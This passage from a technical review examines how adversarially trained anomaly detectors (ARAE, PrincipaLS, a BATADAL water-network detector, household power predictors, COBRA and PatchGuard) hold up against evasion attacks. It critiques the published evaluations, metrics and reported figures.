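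These objections to ARAE's evaluation are fair, but they are less convincing as objections to its training. The PGD-trained autoencoder beats ARAE on the two-sided test, with 0.357 against 0.133 on the digits, but detectors score better on that test when they have low errors on altered normal images. ARAE's clean target gives up those low errors to keep disguised anomalies detectable. The one-sided comparisons don't include ARAE, so they don't show whether this tradeoff helps against evasion.

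Lo and colleagues make the opposite complaint about APAE, that Goodge and colleagues attacked only anomalies. They also reject Goodge and colleagues' view that adversarial training is inapplicable, but concede that training on perturbed normal data makes a detector less robust when the attacker changes only anomalies. They still justify the training because it helps against the stronger attack, which changes both normal data and anomalies. The anomaly-only test is the relevant one for a plant whose intruder wants to hide a forged reading, and its results support Goodge and colleagues' doubts.

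### How PrincipaLS restricts the decoder

PrincipaLS tries more directly to keep the reconstruction errors of anomalies high, by limiting what the decoder can produce. The shared encoder turns a 32 by 32 image into a 4 by 4 grid. According to the published description, each grid position should hold 512 numbers, for a total of 8,192, eight times the number of pixels in a grey image. The plain autoencoder's code in these tests is therefore too large to stop it from copying its input.

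PrincipaLS squeezes this code with two rounds of PCA before the decoder sees it:

1. At each position i, subtract a learned mean vector μ from the vector zᵢ, then measure how far the rest points along one learned direction u. This gives aᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) · u, a single number, so the grid shrinks to a map of 16 numbers.
2. Subtract a learned mean map m from this map a, then project the rest onto eight learned maps, the columns of a matrix U. This gives b = (a − m)U, which is eight numbers.
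3. Rebuild the map of 16 numbers from those eight, as â = bUᵀ + m.
4. Rebuild the vector at each position as âᵢu + μ, and give the result to the decoder.

For example, suppose each position held only two numbers, with μ = (0.5, 0.5) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.8, 0.9) differs from the mean by (0.3, 0.4), so a = 0.5, and rebuilding returns (0.8, 0.9). If an attack shifts the vector to (0.88, 0.84), a is still 0.5 and rebuilding again returns (0.8, 0.9), because the perturbation is at right angles to u. A shift of the same length along u, to (0.86, 0.98), changes a to 0.6 and survives this step. The eight maps then remove whatever part of it doesn't fit the spatial patterns of normal images.

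The directions and means have to keep up with an encoder that changes throughout training. PrincipaLS therefore computes fresh ones from each batch and moves the stored values a little way towards them:

stored value = (1 − η) × old value + η × value from this batch

The rate η starts at 0.1 for μ and u, so a stored mean of 0.50 and a batch mean of 0.60 give a new stored mean of 0.51. The rate for m and U starts at 0.001. Both rates fall tenfold after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and again after 40, and most experiments run for 50. The batches consist of attacked normal images because the method includes PGD training. The stored values are fixed after training, so an attacker can change an image's eight numbers but not the patterns those numbers combine.

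Because those patterns come from normal images, the decoder tends to produce a normal-looking image whatever it receives. In Lo and colleagues' examples with the digit 2 as the normal class, the decoder reconstructs every attacked digit as a 2. An attacked 7 then has a high reconstruction error because the output is a 2 and a small perturbation can't turn the 7 into a 2. The projection argument from the water data applies loosely here. The smaller the set of images the decoder can produce, the farther most anomalies are from that set, and the farther an attacker has to move them.

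A reconstruction detector raises an alarm when it erases a defect, because it compares its output with the original input. That comparison is lost when images are cleaned first and only the cleaned version is passed to a separate detector. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* tried this approach on toothbrush images. With light cleaning, AUROC was 0.936 on unattacked images but only 0.322 under attack. As the cleaning got heavier, AUROC under attack peaked at 0.506. Cleaning beyond that point began to erase the defects along with the perturbations, which lowered AUROC on unattacked images to 0.475.

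Both rounds of PCA contribute. On the digits, AUROC under attack is 0.357 with PGD training alone, 0.566 with the projection onto u added, and 0.706 with the complete method. Keeping more directions weakens the defence, lowering AUROC under attack to 0.621 with four directions instead of one, and to 0.557 with 64. But keeping one map instead of eight loses too much of the image, and AUROC under attack drops to 0.549.

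These figures suggest that much of the benefit comes just from having a short code. An ordinary autoencoder with an eight-number code would be the obvious control, but all seven detectors share the same wide encoder. Even a short code doesn't guarantee high errors on strange images, as Bouman and Heskes found some with very low errors when the code had only two numbers.

Lo and colleagues also report that PrincipaLS's codes move about a thousand times less under attack than those of the other defences. This is weak evidence of robustness, because discarding most of the code almost automatically makes such distances small. The AUROC of 0.246 on CIFAR-10 shows that detection can still be poor when these distances are small.

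The results vary a lot with the normal class. The digit 0, which Lo and colleagues chose for the histograms, is one of the easiest, with an AUROC of 0.912 under attack. The AUROC is only 0.443 when 8 is the normal class and 0.469 when 2 is. Variety within the normal data is an even bigger problem. When both 0 and 2 counted as normal, PGD training made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.052 against 0.051 for no defence, while PrincipaLS reached 0.412. Most detectors outside a benchmark have to accept many kinds of normal data, such as a plant's different operating modes, so the single-class results are probably optimistic.

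### Stronger attacks since 2021

PrincipaLS is differentiable, so ordinary PGD can follow gradients through both projections. Lo and colleagues also built two adaptive attacks that add a term to the loss. One is designed to bypass PrincipaLS by finding images whose codes it hardly changes. The other pushes the projected code away from that of the clean image. Both were weaker than plain PGD, and giving the extra term more weight weakened them further.

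Other checks were also reassuring. Iterative attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat the transfer attack, larger budgets did more damage, and an attack with no budget limit brought AUROC to zero. A defence that merely hid its gradients would often fail such checks. Still, two failed attacks by the defence's own designers are weak evidence of robustness. An attacker might instead search the autoencoder's eight-number codes for the output closest to the anomaly, then move the anomaly towards that output.

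Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, retested PrincipaLS and APAE with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They also attacked both normal images and anomalies, with a budget of 4/255, or 2/255 for MVTec-AD.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | APAE | 0.925 | 0.347 | 0.286 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
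| Fashion-MNIST | APAE | 0.861 | 0.195 | 0.133 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.910 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | APAE | 0.552 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.577 | 0.332 | 0.296 |
| MVTec-AD | APAE | 0.621 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.638 | 0.243 | 0.126 |

PrincipaLS was more robust than APAE in every case, but AutoAttack was always stronger than PGD and halved the AUROC on MVTec-AD. On the digits, a budget less than a sixth of the one Lo and colleagues used lowered AUROC to 0.773. This suggests that their five-step attack could have been stronger, unless the two groups trained the network differently.

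The retest is not entirely independent. Its clean figures match the 2021 ones almost exactly, as does its PGD figure for PrincipaLS on MVTec-AD, so some numbers may be copies. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues report a further test with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, but its PGD results for PrincipaLS on the digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are identical to those for 100 steps, so it would be unwise to count it as separate evidence. AutoAttack is also a general-purpose attack, so Lo and colleagues' two attempts appear to be the only published attacks designed specifically against PrincipaLS.

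*Killing it with Zero-Shot* also describes a detector that gets around the missing labels differently, by using a classifier that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet, which has labels. The detector reconstructs nothing and scores each image by the distance from its features to those of the nearest normal images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.897 on clean images and 0.606 under AutoAttack, about twice that of PrincipaLS under the same attack. With features from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, its AUROC under attack was zero, so the adversarial training was essential. But ImageNet contains many of the animals and vehicles that serve as anomalies in CIFAR-10. On MVTec-AD, whose defects look like nothing in ImageNet, the AUROC under AutoAttack was 0.288.

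## A water-network detector before and after adversarial training

ARAE's loss needs only normal data, so a developer can use it on sensor readings as well as images. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* (Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, 2024) tests it on a detector for BATADAL, the simulated water network. Robustness improved by one measure and worsened by another. When the attacker could change every feature, the average change that hid an attack sample was 75% larger after adversarial training, but the share of samples that the attacker failed to hide fell from 22.7% to 18.3%. These results can both be true because the average almost certainly excludes the samples that the attacker failed to hide. A study of household power consumption reports much clearer gains, but its test doesn't involve an attacker who tries to fool the model.

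### One autoencoder and three losses

The detector comes from *Enhanced Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Water Distribution Systems* (Stojanović, Neuschmied and colleagues, 2022). It computes features from the raw readings, runs them through an autoencoder and smooths the scores. The encoder and decoder each have four layers with tanh activations between them, and the code has 18 dimensions. The autoencoder takes 51 features, but BATADAL has only 43 signals, so some features are presumably calculated from others. An attacker who changes all 51 independently may therefore produce values that no set of sensor readings could give.

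Flatscher and colleagues trained this network in three ways. The original version minimises the ordinary reconstruction error. The adversarially trained version uses ARAE's loss on inputs altered by PGD, with a weight of 0.091 instead of 0.1 on the latent-consistency term. The third version, sensitivity training, replaces the attack with random noise h:

||x − Dec(Enc(x))|| + 1.0 × ||Enc(x) − Enc(x + h)||

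This takes much less compute, because the noise requires no gradients and adds only one pass through the encoder. The first term uses the clean input, so the noise affects only the code.

The perturbations are tiny in both cases. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.000015 per feature, and the PGD step in training is 0.0000007. Flatscher and colleagues don't give the number of training steps, but even 1,000 of them could move a feature by at most 0.0007. In the later test with all features open, the average successful attack on the original detector moved the input by a distance equivalent to changing every feature by about 0.09. An automatic search picked the training values, but Flatscher and colleagues don't say what the search optimised. A search for the lowest error on clean data would favour perturbations close to zero. The differences between the three detectors may therefore come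 mainly from chance variation between training runs.

### The attack and its results

The test set has 2,089 samples, of which 407 come from attacks on the network. Flatscher and colleagues ran white-box PGD on those 407 for up to 10,000 steps to lower the reconstruction error, with no perturbation budget. They repeated this with only about 75%, 50% and 25% of the features allowed to change, and then with only one. For each sample, they chose the features that had the most effect at the first step.

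They report the share of samples that PGD failed to bring below the threshold. They also report the "hardness of evasion", which is the average Euclidean distance between a sample and its disguised version, divided by the number of open features.

| Features open | Original: mean change | Original: failed | Adversarial: mean change | Adversarial: failed | Sensitivity: mean change | Sensitivity: failed |
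|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (100%) | 0.01229 | 22.7% | 0.02154 | 18.3% | 0.00871 | 22.0% |
| 37 (75%) | 0.01138 | 24.7% | 0.00820 | 18.8% | 0.00969 | 21.5% |
| 25 (50%) | 0.00688 | 26.7% | 0.01069 | 22.5% | 0.01038 | 25.7% |
| 13 (25%) | 0.00180 | 42.1% | 0.02100 | 44.3% | 0.00220 | 39.1% |
| 1 (2%) | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 60.9% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 58.2% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 61.3% |

The division makes rows hard to compare. Changing every open feature by 0.1 gives a score of 0.014 when 51 features are open and 0.1 when one is.

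The paper's text doesn't always match these figures. It calls the adversarially trained model's hardness the highest "across the board", although it is the lowest of the three with 75% and 2% of the features open, and an earlier sentence mentions both exceptions. The discussion correctly says that this model had the fewest failed attacks in four of the five tests, but the conclusion says three. The text also says that both new training methods clearly beat the original when few features are open, but adversarial training did worse than the original on both measures with one feature open, and sensitivity training had fewer failed attacks than the original with 13 open. The abstract more accurately says that no method improved on the original in every experiment.

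### A higher average with easier evasion

The measure is older than this paper. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) defines hardness of evasion as the smallest change that evades detection, averaged over all attack samples, and credits earlier work for it. Calculating that average requires knowing the smallest change for every sample. If PGD fails on a fifth of the samples, their smallest changes are unknown, and the researcher has to decide how to handle them.

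Flatscher and colleagues don't say how they handled failed attacks when averaging the distances, but the bottom row of their table shows that they either left them out or entered them as zero. A failed attack would have taken thousands of steps and ended much farther from its starting point than that row's mean of 4.8 × 10⁻⁹. About 61% of attacks on the original detector failed in that row, which leaves 159 successes. If the mean is taken over those successes, their changes add up to less than 0.000001. The smaller of the paper's two step sizes for the attack is 0.0000001, so at most seven of the 159 samples needed a step. The detector was already missing the rest.

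Leaving out the samples on which the attack fails removes the hardest ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with the true smallest changes that fool a set of image classifiers, and found that PGD succeeded less often when the smallest change was larger. So when a detector becomes easier to fool, the attack starts to succeed on some hard samples, and their large distances are then included in the average.

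Five invented samples show the effect. The numbers are the changes that PGD found:

| Sample | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | failed | 1.9 |
| E | failed | failed |
| Mean of the successes | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share failed | 40% | 20% |

Four samples became easier to disguise and none became harder, yet the mean rose from 0.4 to 0.7. On the three samples where the attack succeeded both times, the mean fell from 0.4 to 0.3. The median over all five samples, counting failures as larger than any success, also fell, from 0.6 to 0.5.

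This might explain the whole rise from 0.01229 to 0.02154. If the samples that evaded the original detector needed exactly the same changes after training, the additional 4.4% of samples would have to average 0.184, fifteen times the original mean, and more than that if some of them needed no change. Such a high average is possible because reconstruction errors in this data range over several orders of magnitude, and a few extreme samples can dominate a mean. But the published averages can't rule out that many samples really did become harder to disguise.

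The other rows also suggest that hard samples drop out. Multiplying by the number of features to undo the division gives the original detector's mean distance, which falls from 0.63 with 51 features open to 0.02 with 13. Closing features can't reduce the smallest distance needed to get a given sample below the threshold, because an attacker with all 51 open could make the same changes. Some of the fall occurs because PGD's sign steps add unnecessary distance when many features are open, but much of it is probably due to losing the hard samples.

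A better summary would plot the share of samples still detected against the size of the allowed change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends such curves for classifiers because the curves of two models can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on the size of the change. For BATADAL we know only the two ends of each curve. With no change allowed, the bottom row implies that the original detector caught about 61% of the samples and the adversarially trained one about 58%. With unlimited changes to every feature, they caught 22.7% and 18.3%. The adversarially trained detector caught fewer samples at both ends but might have caught more somewhere in between.

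The best evidence for adversarial training is the test with 13 open features. If the bottom row gives the share caught without an attack, PGD hid 31% of the samples that the original detector would have caught, and 24% of those that the adversarially trained detector would have caught. With all 51 features open, the figures are 63% before adversarial training and 69% after.

### Thresholds, chance and seven attacks

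Each detector uses the threshold that gives it the highest F1 score. Finding that threshold requires labelled attacks, and Flatscher and colleagues don't say which data they used. On undisguised test data, F1 was 0.668 for the original detector, 0.678 after adversarial training and 0.656 after sensitivity training.

Detectors with similar F1 scores can have different false-positive rates (FPRs). Combining the F1 scores with the detection rates implied by the bottom row gives an FPR of about 5.2% for the original detector, 3.3% for the adversarially trained one and 6.2% for the sensitivity-trained one. So the adversarially trained detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more undisguised attacks. A stricter threshold would have made attacks on it harder to hide, which may explain some of the difference in failed attacks. Setting all three detectors to the same FPR would have avoided this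 problem.

Flatscher and colleagues attribute the differences in F1 to chance, and they are probably right. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, trained a different autoencoder on BATADAL five times and got a mean F1 of 0.478 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is three times the gap between 0.668 and 0.678. They set their threshold using only normal data, which may partly explain the lower score.

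There is also reason to doubt the robustness figures. Adversarial training multiplied the mean change by 1.75, 0.72, 1.55 and 11.7 in the first four rows, and nothing about the method explains that pattern. The paper reports no repeated training runs. In addition, 12 of the 15 failure percentages don't correspond to any whole number of samples out of 407. They may be averages over runs that the paper doesn't mention, or Flatscher and colleagues may have counted a different set of samples.

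The 407 samples also contain less information than their number suggests, because they are hourly readings from just seven attacks, and neighbouring hours of the same attack look much alike. The drop from 22.7% to 18.3% amounts to about 18 hours, and BATADAL's attacks last between 24 and 110 hours, so part of a single attack could account for the whole difference.

### An unlimited attack should not fail

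An attacker who can change every feature by any amount can replay a normal reading, as Erba and colleagues did. An evasion therefore exists for every sample, and the attacks that failed in the top row did so because PGD didn't find it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, says that an unlimited attack should eventually succeed every time, and that anything less indicates a mistake in applying it. Flatscher and colleagues explain that some reconstruction errors started very high and that PGD converged before lowering them enough.

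The failure column therefore measures how well PGD works on each network as well as how robust the network is. The distances have a similar problem, since PGD finds a change that works but not necessarily the smallest one. Surprisingly, an attacker who could set the single most influential feature to any value hid almost none of the samples that the original detector had caught. The samples just above the threshold, at least, should have been easy to hide. The attack may have stopped too early or used too small a step.

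A test without gradients would have helped, and the guidelines recommend one to check whether a defence has merely made its gradients less useful to the attacker. Flatscher and colleagues tested only white-box attacks and left black-box attacks, which they call more realistic, to future work. One candidate is the boundary attack, which needs only the detector's decisions. It can start from a normal reading that raises no alarm and move towards the attack sample for as long as the alarm stays off. Because the starting point already evades detection, the attack would give a distance for every sample, and the average would no longer depend on which samples PGD hid. If the attacker can change only some features, a starting point may not exist, and those failures would also be evidence about the detector.

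### Clear gains on household power data

Madabhushi and Dewri (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, studied an attacker who takes over air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers and switches them on together to destabilise the power grid. Their detector watches one household. It predicts the next minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes and raises an alarm when the prediction is too far off:

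score = |predicted − observed| / average of all earlier prediction errors

The study compared three predictors. The simplest is an MLP, a plain network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The other two are an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM, which adds convolutional layers to an LSTM.

Each attack adds between 1 and 100 kW to randomly chosen minutes, which make up between 5% and 100% of the test data. Combining 100 sizes with 20 proportions gives 2,000 test cases. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and doesn't adjust the attack to evade it.

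The ordinary MLP did badly because its predictions followed recent consumption. When an attack raised recent consumption by 50 kW, the MLP predicted about 50 kW more for the next minute too, so a continuing attack produced only a small error. When the attack paused, the prediction stayed high, and normal consumption set off an alarm.

For adversarial training, Madabhushi and Dewri altered only the last of the 60 values, in 5% of the training inputs, by between 4 and 13 kW. FGSM or PGD chose the direction that lowers the prediction error, the reverse of the usual training attack. The target remained the true next value, so the network learned not to follow a sudden jump. The trained MLP's predictions stayed below 5 kW. These are the average results on the main dataset:

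| Predictor | Training | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Ordinary | 0.553 | 0.484 | 0.559 |
| | FGSM | 0.986 | 0.050 | 0.978 |
| | PGD | 0.986 | 0.046 | 0.980 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.514 | 0.441 | 0.541 |
| | FGSM | 0.951 | 0.122 | 0.938 |
| | PGD | 0.557 | 0.387 | 0.600 |
| CNN-LSTM | Ordinary | 0.964 | 0.059 | 0.969 |
| | FGSM | 0.961 | 0.053 | 0.971 |
| | PGD | 0.963 | 0.053 | 0.973 |

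Adversarial training improved the MLP from little better than guessing to slightly better than the CNN-LSTM without such training. Results on two other datasets, from Mexico and Norway, were similar. The CNN-LSTM hardly changed, since its predictions had never moved much with the surges. For the LSTM, training on the weaker FGSM attack worked much better than training on PGD.

The MLP's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Madabhushi and Dewri trained it on 11 successive three-month periods and tested each version on the following month. FGSM training raised average precision from 0.48 to 0.60, with a p-value of 0.00098. That is the lowest p-value possible in their test with 11 pairs, so average precision improved in all 11.

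But the gain may have little to do with adversarial attacks. Adding a random 4 to 13 kW to the last value, without using gradients, worked nearly as well for the MLP, though it helped the LSTM less and made the CNN-LSTM worse. For the MLP, at least, the benefit came from training on surges so that the network learned to ignore them.

For attacks below 20 kW that affect more than 70% of the minutes, FGSM training cut the MLP's false-positive rate (FPR) from 85% to 3%, although the paper's summary gives the final figure as 30%. A bigger problem is that the 5% FPR in the table is hard to reconcile with the threshold of 0.92. That threshold is the 80th percentile of scores on clean validation data, so about 20% of clean minutes, or 288 a day, should exceed it.

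The FPR is probably low because the score divides each error by an average that includes errors made during the attack. Suppose the usual error is 0.3 kW and an attack adds 10 kW to half of the minutes. If the predictor ignores the surges, the average error rises to about 5.15 kW. An attacked minute then scores about 1.9 and a normal one about 0.06, far below the threshold. A large attack thus suppresses false alarms by itself. In a household that nobody is attacking, the FPR could be much closer to 20%.

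The same denominator may explain why gradual attacks are harder to detect. The FGSM-trained MLP's TPR fell from 0.986 to 0.796 when the added power ramped up instead of jumping to its full value. The early part of a ramp has a smaller error than the ramp's average, so it can score below 0.92 once earlier ramps have raised that average. Madabhushi and Dewri instead attribute the drop to the smaller steps, which look more like normal fluctuations.

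Madabhushi and Dewri acknowledge that their trained models underpredict and may raise false alarms when a customer's own consumption surges. A car charger draws about 7 kW and a water heater about 4.5 kW, both within the range that the network learned to ignore.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ most in what they call an attack. Flatscher and colleagues start with an anomaly and use the detector's gradients to hide it. Madabhushi and Dewri add an anomaly and test whether the detector flags it. Their results therefore concern undisguised anomalies, and adversarial training barely affected detection of those on BATADAL. Nobody tried to evade the trained power predictors with a gradient attack.

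The predictor also makes the training problem easier. Its score comes from comparing a prediction with a new measurement that wasn't among its inputs. If a surge in earlier readings doesn't affect the prediction, the next surging reading produces a large error. An autoencoder has to estimate the normal reading from an input that includes the suspicious one, so an attacker who changes that reading changes both the reconstruction and the value it is compared with.

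There was also more to fix in the power study. The training directly targeted an obvious fault in the MLP and the LSTM, while the CNN-LSTM, which started with an AUROC of 0.969, gained almost nothing. The BATADAL autoencoder had no single known fault of this kind.

Finally, the training perturbations were much closer in size to the test attacks for the power predictors than for Flatscher and colleagues' autoencoder. The power predictors trained on jumps of 4 to 13 kW and faced attacks of 1 to 100 kW. The autoencoder trained with steps of 0.0000007 and faced changes of around 0.09 per feature. Retraining it with perturbations of around 0.09, over several runs and at a fixed false-alarm rate, would be a much better test of whether ARAE's loss helps a water network.

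## Training with artificial and adversarial anomalies

ARAE, PrincipaLS and the BATADAL detector were all trained on normal data alone, so their training included no disguised anomalies. A developer can add artificial anomalies, such as normal images with a damaged patch, and attack them during training as an intruder would attack a real anomaly. Two recent image detectors, COBRA and PatchGuard, are trained this way and have much higher reported AUROCs under attack than earlier defences, although neither is an autoencoder. A third method, ROAST, uses altered medical readings as artificial anomalies. One of its detectors is an autoencoder, but the attackers it considers never try to evade the detectors.

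### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on a large, varied collection of outliers that shared no examples with the anomalies in the test. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the training loss:

average of L over normal inputs + λ × average of L_OE over outliers

L is the detector's usual loss, L_OE is small when the detector treats an outlier as anomalous, and λ sets the balance between the two. Most of their detectors were classifiers that flag an input when they are unsure of its class, so L_OE trained them to be unsure about outliers. When set to catch 95% of anomalies, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged 34.9% of normal images without outlier exposure and 9.5% with it.

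The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 million small images collected from the web. No similar collection exists for a water plant, but a detector's developer can create artificial anomalies, called pseudo-anomalies, by distorting normal data.

### A margin for attacked anomalies

Outlier exposure needs a different L_OE when the detector produces a score instead of class probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues used a margin ranking loss, which *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) applies to mobile robots. For a normal input x and an outlier a, it is

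max(0, γ + score(x) − score(a))

The loss falls to zero once the outlier scores at least γ higher than the normal input.

*MAGAN* (2017) uses a similar loss directly on reconstruction error. It builds on *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), which trains an image generator against an autoencoder. The autoencoder has to reconstruct real images well and generated images badly, so its loss is err(x) + max(0, m − err(g)), where g is a generated image and m is the margin. Replacing g with an attacked anomaly gives a loss for practising against evasion:

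err(x) + λ × max(0, m − min over δ with ||δ||∞ ≤ ε of err(a + δ))

The inner minimum is the evasion attack, which PGD can approximate. The margin m should be above the alarm threshold. The outer maximum stops training from pushing an anomaly's error higher once it exceeds m. Without this maximum, the network could keep lowering its loss by reconstructing anomalies less and less accurately. To defend against false-alarm attacks too, a developer can also attack x during training.

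To trace one update, take the example in which normal data lie on the horizontal axis. Suppose the network reconstructs (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, k × x₂), where k is a learned weight. Every normal point has x₂ = 0, so its error is zero for any k, and training on normal data does not constrain k. Let k = 0.75, with a threshold of 0.2, a margin of 0.5, a budget of 0.3 and λ = 1.

1. The batch contains the normal point (5, 0), with an error of 0, and the artificial anomaly (3, 1), with an error of 0.25.
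2. The attack moves the anomaly to (3, 0.7). Its error falls to 0.175, which is below the threshold.
3. The loss is 0 + (0.5 − 0.175) = 0.325.
4. The loss grows by 0.7 for each unit of k. With a step size of 0.5, the optimiser therefore lowers k by 0.35, to 0.40.
5. The attacked anomaly now has an error of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the alarm sounds. The loss has fallen to 0.08.

Real normal data scatter around the axis, so the update also raises their errors. A normal point at (5, 0.05) had an error of 0.0125 before the update and has 0.03 after it. Every error is now 2.4 times as large. An operator who resets the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate will raise it from 0.2 to 0.48, and the attacked anomaly will evade the detector again. A deep network can do better because it can learn to reproduce small variations but not large departures. The margin loss doesn't guarantee this, so the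 developer has to compare TPRs at the same FPR before and after training.

Some autoencoders are trained on pseudo-anomalies without a margin. *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (2021) trains the network to turn each pseudo-anomaly back into the normal input it was made from. If this succeeds, the pseudo-anomaly's reconstruction error equals the size of the distortion, as with ARAE's clean target.

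Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, add a second network that looks for distortions the autoencoder reproduces too well. For each normal input x it outputs a distortion n, and it trains to minimise

||AE(x + n) − (x + n)||² − λ × ||n||²

The first term favours distortions that remain after reconstruction, and the second favours large ones. The autoencoder then learns to reconstruct x from x + n, and training alternates between the two networks.

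This resembles an evasion attack, since it searches for inputs far from normal data that still have low error. But it starts from normal data and sets no fixed limit on the size of the distortion. A larger distortion improves the second network's objective only while the error is below √λ times the distortion's length. Astrid and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for video, so larger distortions stop helping once the autoencoder removes about a third of the distortion. For images they set it to 10, so larger distortions help even when the autoencoder removes them completely. They aimed to improve detection of ordinary anomalies, not attacked ones.

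### COBRA

Mirzaei and colleagues propose the detector COBRA in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs*. It makes a pseudo-anomaly by applying at least two harsh transformations, in random order, to a normal image. These include rotating the image, shuffling its quarters, blurring it heavily, and pasting one part over another.

Some harsh transformations leave an image normal (a rotated screw is not defective), so COBRA filters the results. It trains a classifier to recognise which transformation an image has undergone, then fits a mixture of Gaussians to that classifier's features for normal images. It accepts a distorted image only if its features are less likely than those of about 95% of normal images, and otherwise tries new transformations. Skipping this filter lowered AUROC on MVTec-AD, the photographs of industrial products, from 0.891 to 0.760 on clean images and from 0.751 to 0.682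 under attack.

The loss compares images by the similarity of their features. Let s⁺ be the similarity between two mildly altered versions of the same image, and s⁻ the similarity between the image and its harshly distorted counterpart. For each image, the main part of the loss is

−log[ (exp(s⁺/t) − exp(s⁻/t)) / total ]

where t is a constant and the total sums the exponentials over the image's pairs with the rest of the batch. Training raises s⁺ and lowers s⁻. An ordinary contrastive loss also pushes images apart, but mostly pairs of different images that may both be normal. COBRA adds a term specifically for normal images and their distorted counterparts, which definitely belong on opposite sides. (The printed formula is undefined when s⁻ exceeds s⁺, so the actual implementation presumably differs.) A second loss trains a classifier to tell normal images from pseudo-anomalies.

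COBRA uses ten steps of PGD to perturb both normal images and pseudo-anomalies so that the combined loss rises, and trains the network on the perturbed images alongside the originals. At test time, it scores an image by how much its features differ from those of the most similar normal training image.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested the detectors with 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starts, attacking both normal and anomalous images. They limited perturbations to 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones, including those in MVTec-AD. In the table, ZARND is the detector from *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, and Transformaly has no defence. Each cell gives AUROC on clean images, then under attack.

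| Detector | Average of ten datasets | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Transformaly | 0.881 / 0.041 | 0.885 / 0.022 |
| PrincipaLS | 0.658 / 0.343 | 0.636 / 0.244 |
| ZARND | 0.804 / 0.397 | 0.716 / 0.301 |
| COBRA | 0.841 / 0.658 | 0.891 / 0.751 |

The paper's headline improvement of 26.1% is in percentage points of AUROC, which rose from 0.397 to 0.658. The relative gain is 66%.

The most informative experiment removes one ingredient at a time. These are the results on MVTec-AD:

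| Pseudo-anomalies | Adversarial training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.576 | 0.108 |
| Yes | No | 0.952 | 0.058 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.891 | 0.751 |

Neither component alone protects much against attacks. Adversarial training also lowers clean AUROC by 0.061 and raises training time from 9 hours to 95, close to the elevenfold increase expected from ten attack steps.

COBRA's robustness is limited. On MVTec-AD, its AUROC drops below 0.5 at an attack budget of 5/255 and to 0.342 at 8/255. Even at 2/255, catching 95% of defects means false alarms on 36.8% of normal products, compared with 18.5% without an attack, and both rates are too high for factory use.

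A few of the figures also look wrong. On carpet images, AUROC rises from 0.607 to 0.849 under attack, and when the digit 1 is the normal class, it rises from 0.399 to 0.993. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so a competent attack should never help the detector this much. Either the clean figures contain errors or the attack sometimes moves scores in the wrong direction.

### PatchGuard

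*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) also marks where the anomaly is in the image. It shares three authors with COBRA, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

To make a pseudo-anomaly, PatchGuard uses an ordinary image classifier to estimate which part of a picture is the object and which is background. It places a tilted rectangle on the object, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height, and applies harsh transformations only inside it. Most of the resulting image is normal, and the developer knows exactly which pixels are abnormal.

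A vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and lets them exchange information, then gives each patch an anomaly score. A patch counts as anomalous if the distortion covers more than 5% of its pixels. The loss is

sum over patches of CE(score, label) + α × R

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. R is large when each patch draws information from only a few others, which Nafez and colleagues argue makes the network easier to attack. During training, ten steps of PGD perturb normal images and pseudo-anomalies to raise this loss, within a budget of 8/255. The image's score is the average of its five highest patch scores.

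PatchGuard's average AUROC over eight industrial and medical datasets was 0.893 on clean images and 0.741 under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The best earlier method, RODEO, which also trains adversarially on artificial anomalies, scored 0.715 on clean images and 0.209 under attack. On MVTec-AD, PatchGuard scored 0.711 under attack and PrincipaLS scored 0.106. The paper doesn't compare PatchGuard with COBRA, but a version of PatchGuard trained and tested at 2/255 scored 0.803 on MVTec-AD, where COBRA had 0.751.

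Much of the gain comes from the network itself. These are the results on MVTec-AD when Nafez and colleagues changed one part of the method:

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| Without R | 0.893 | 0.607 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.947 | 0.129 |
| With a ResNet-50 instead of the transformer | 0.881 | 0.276 |
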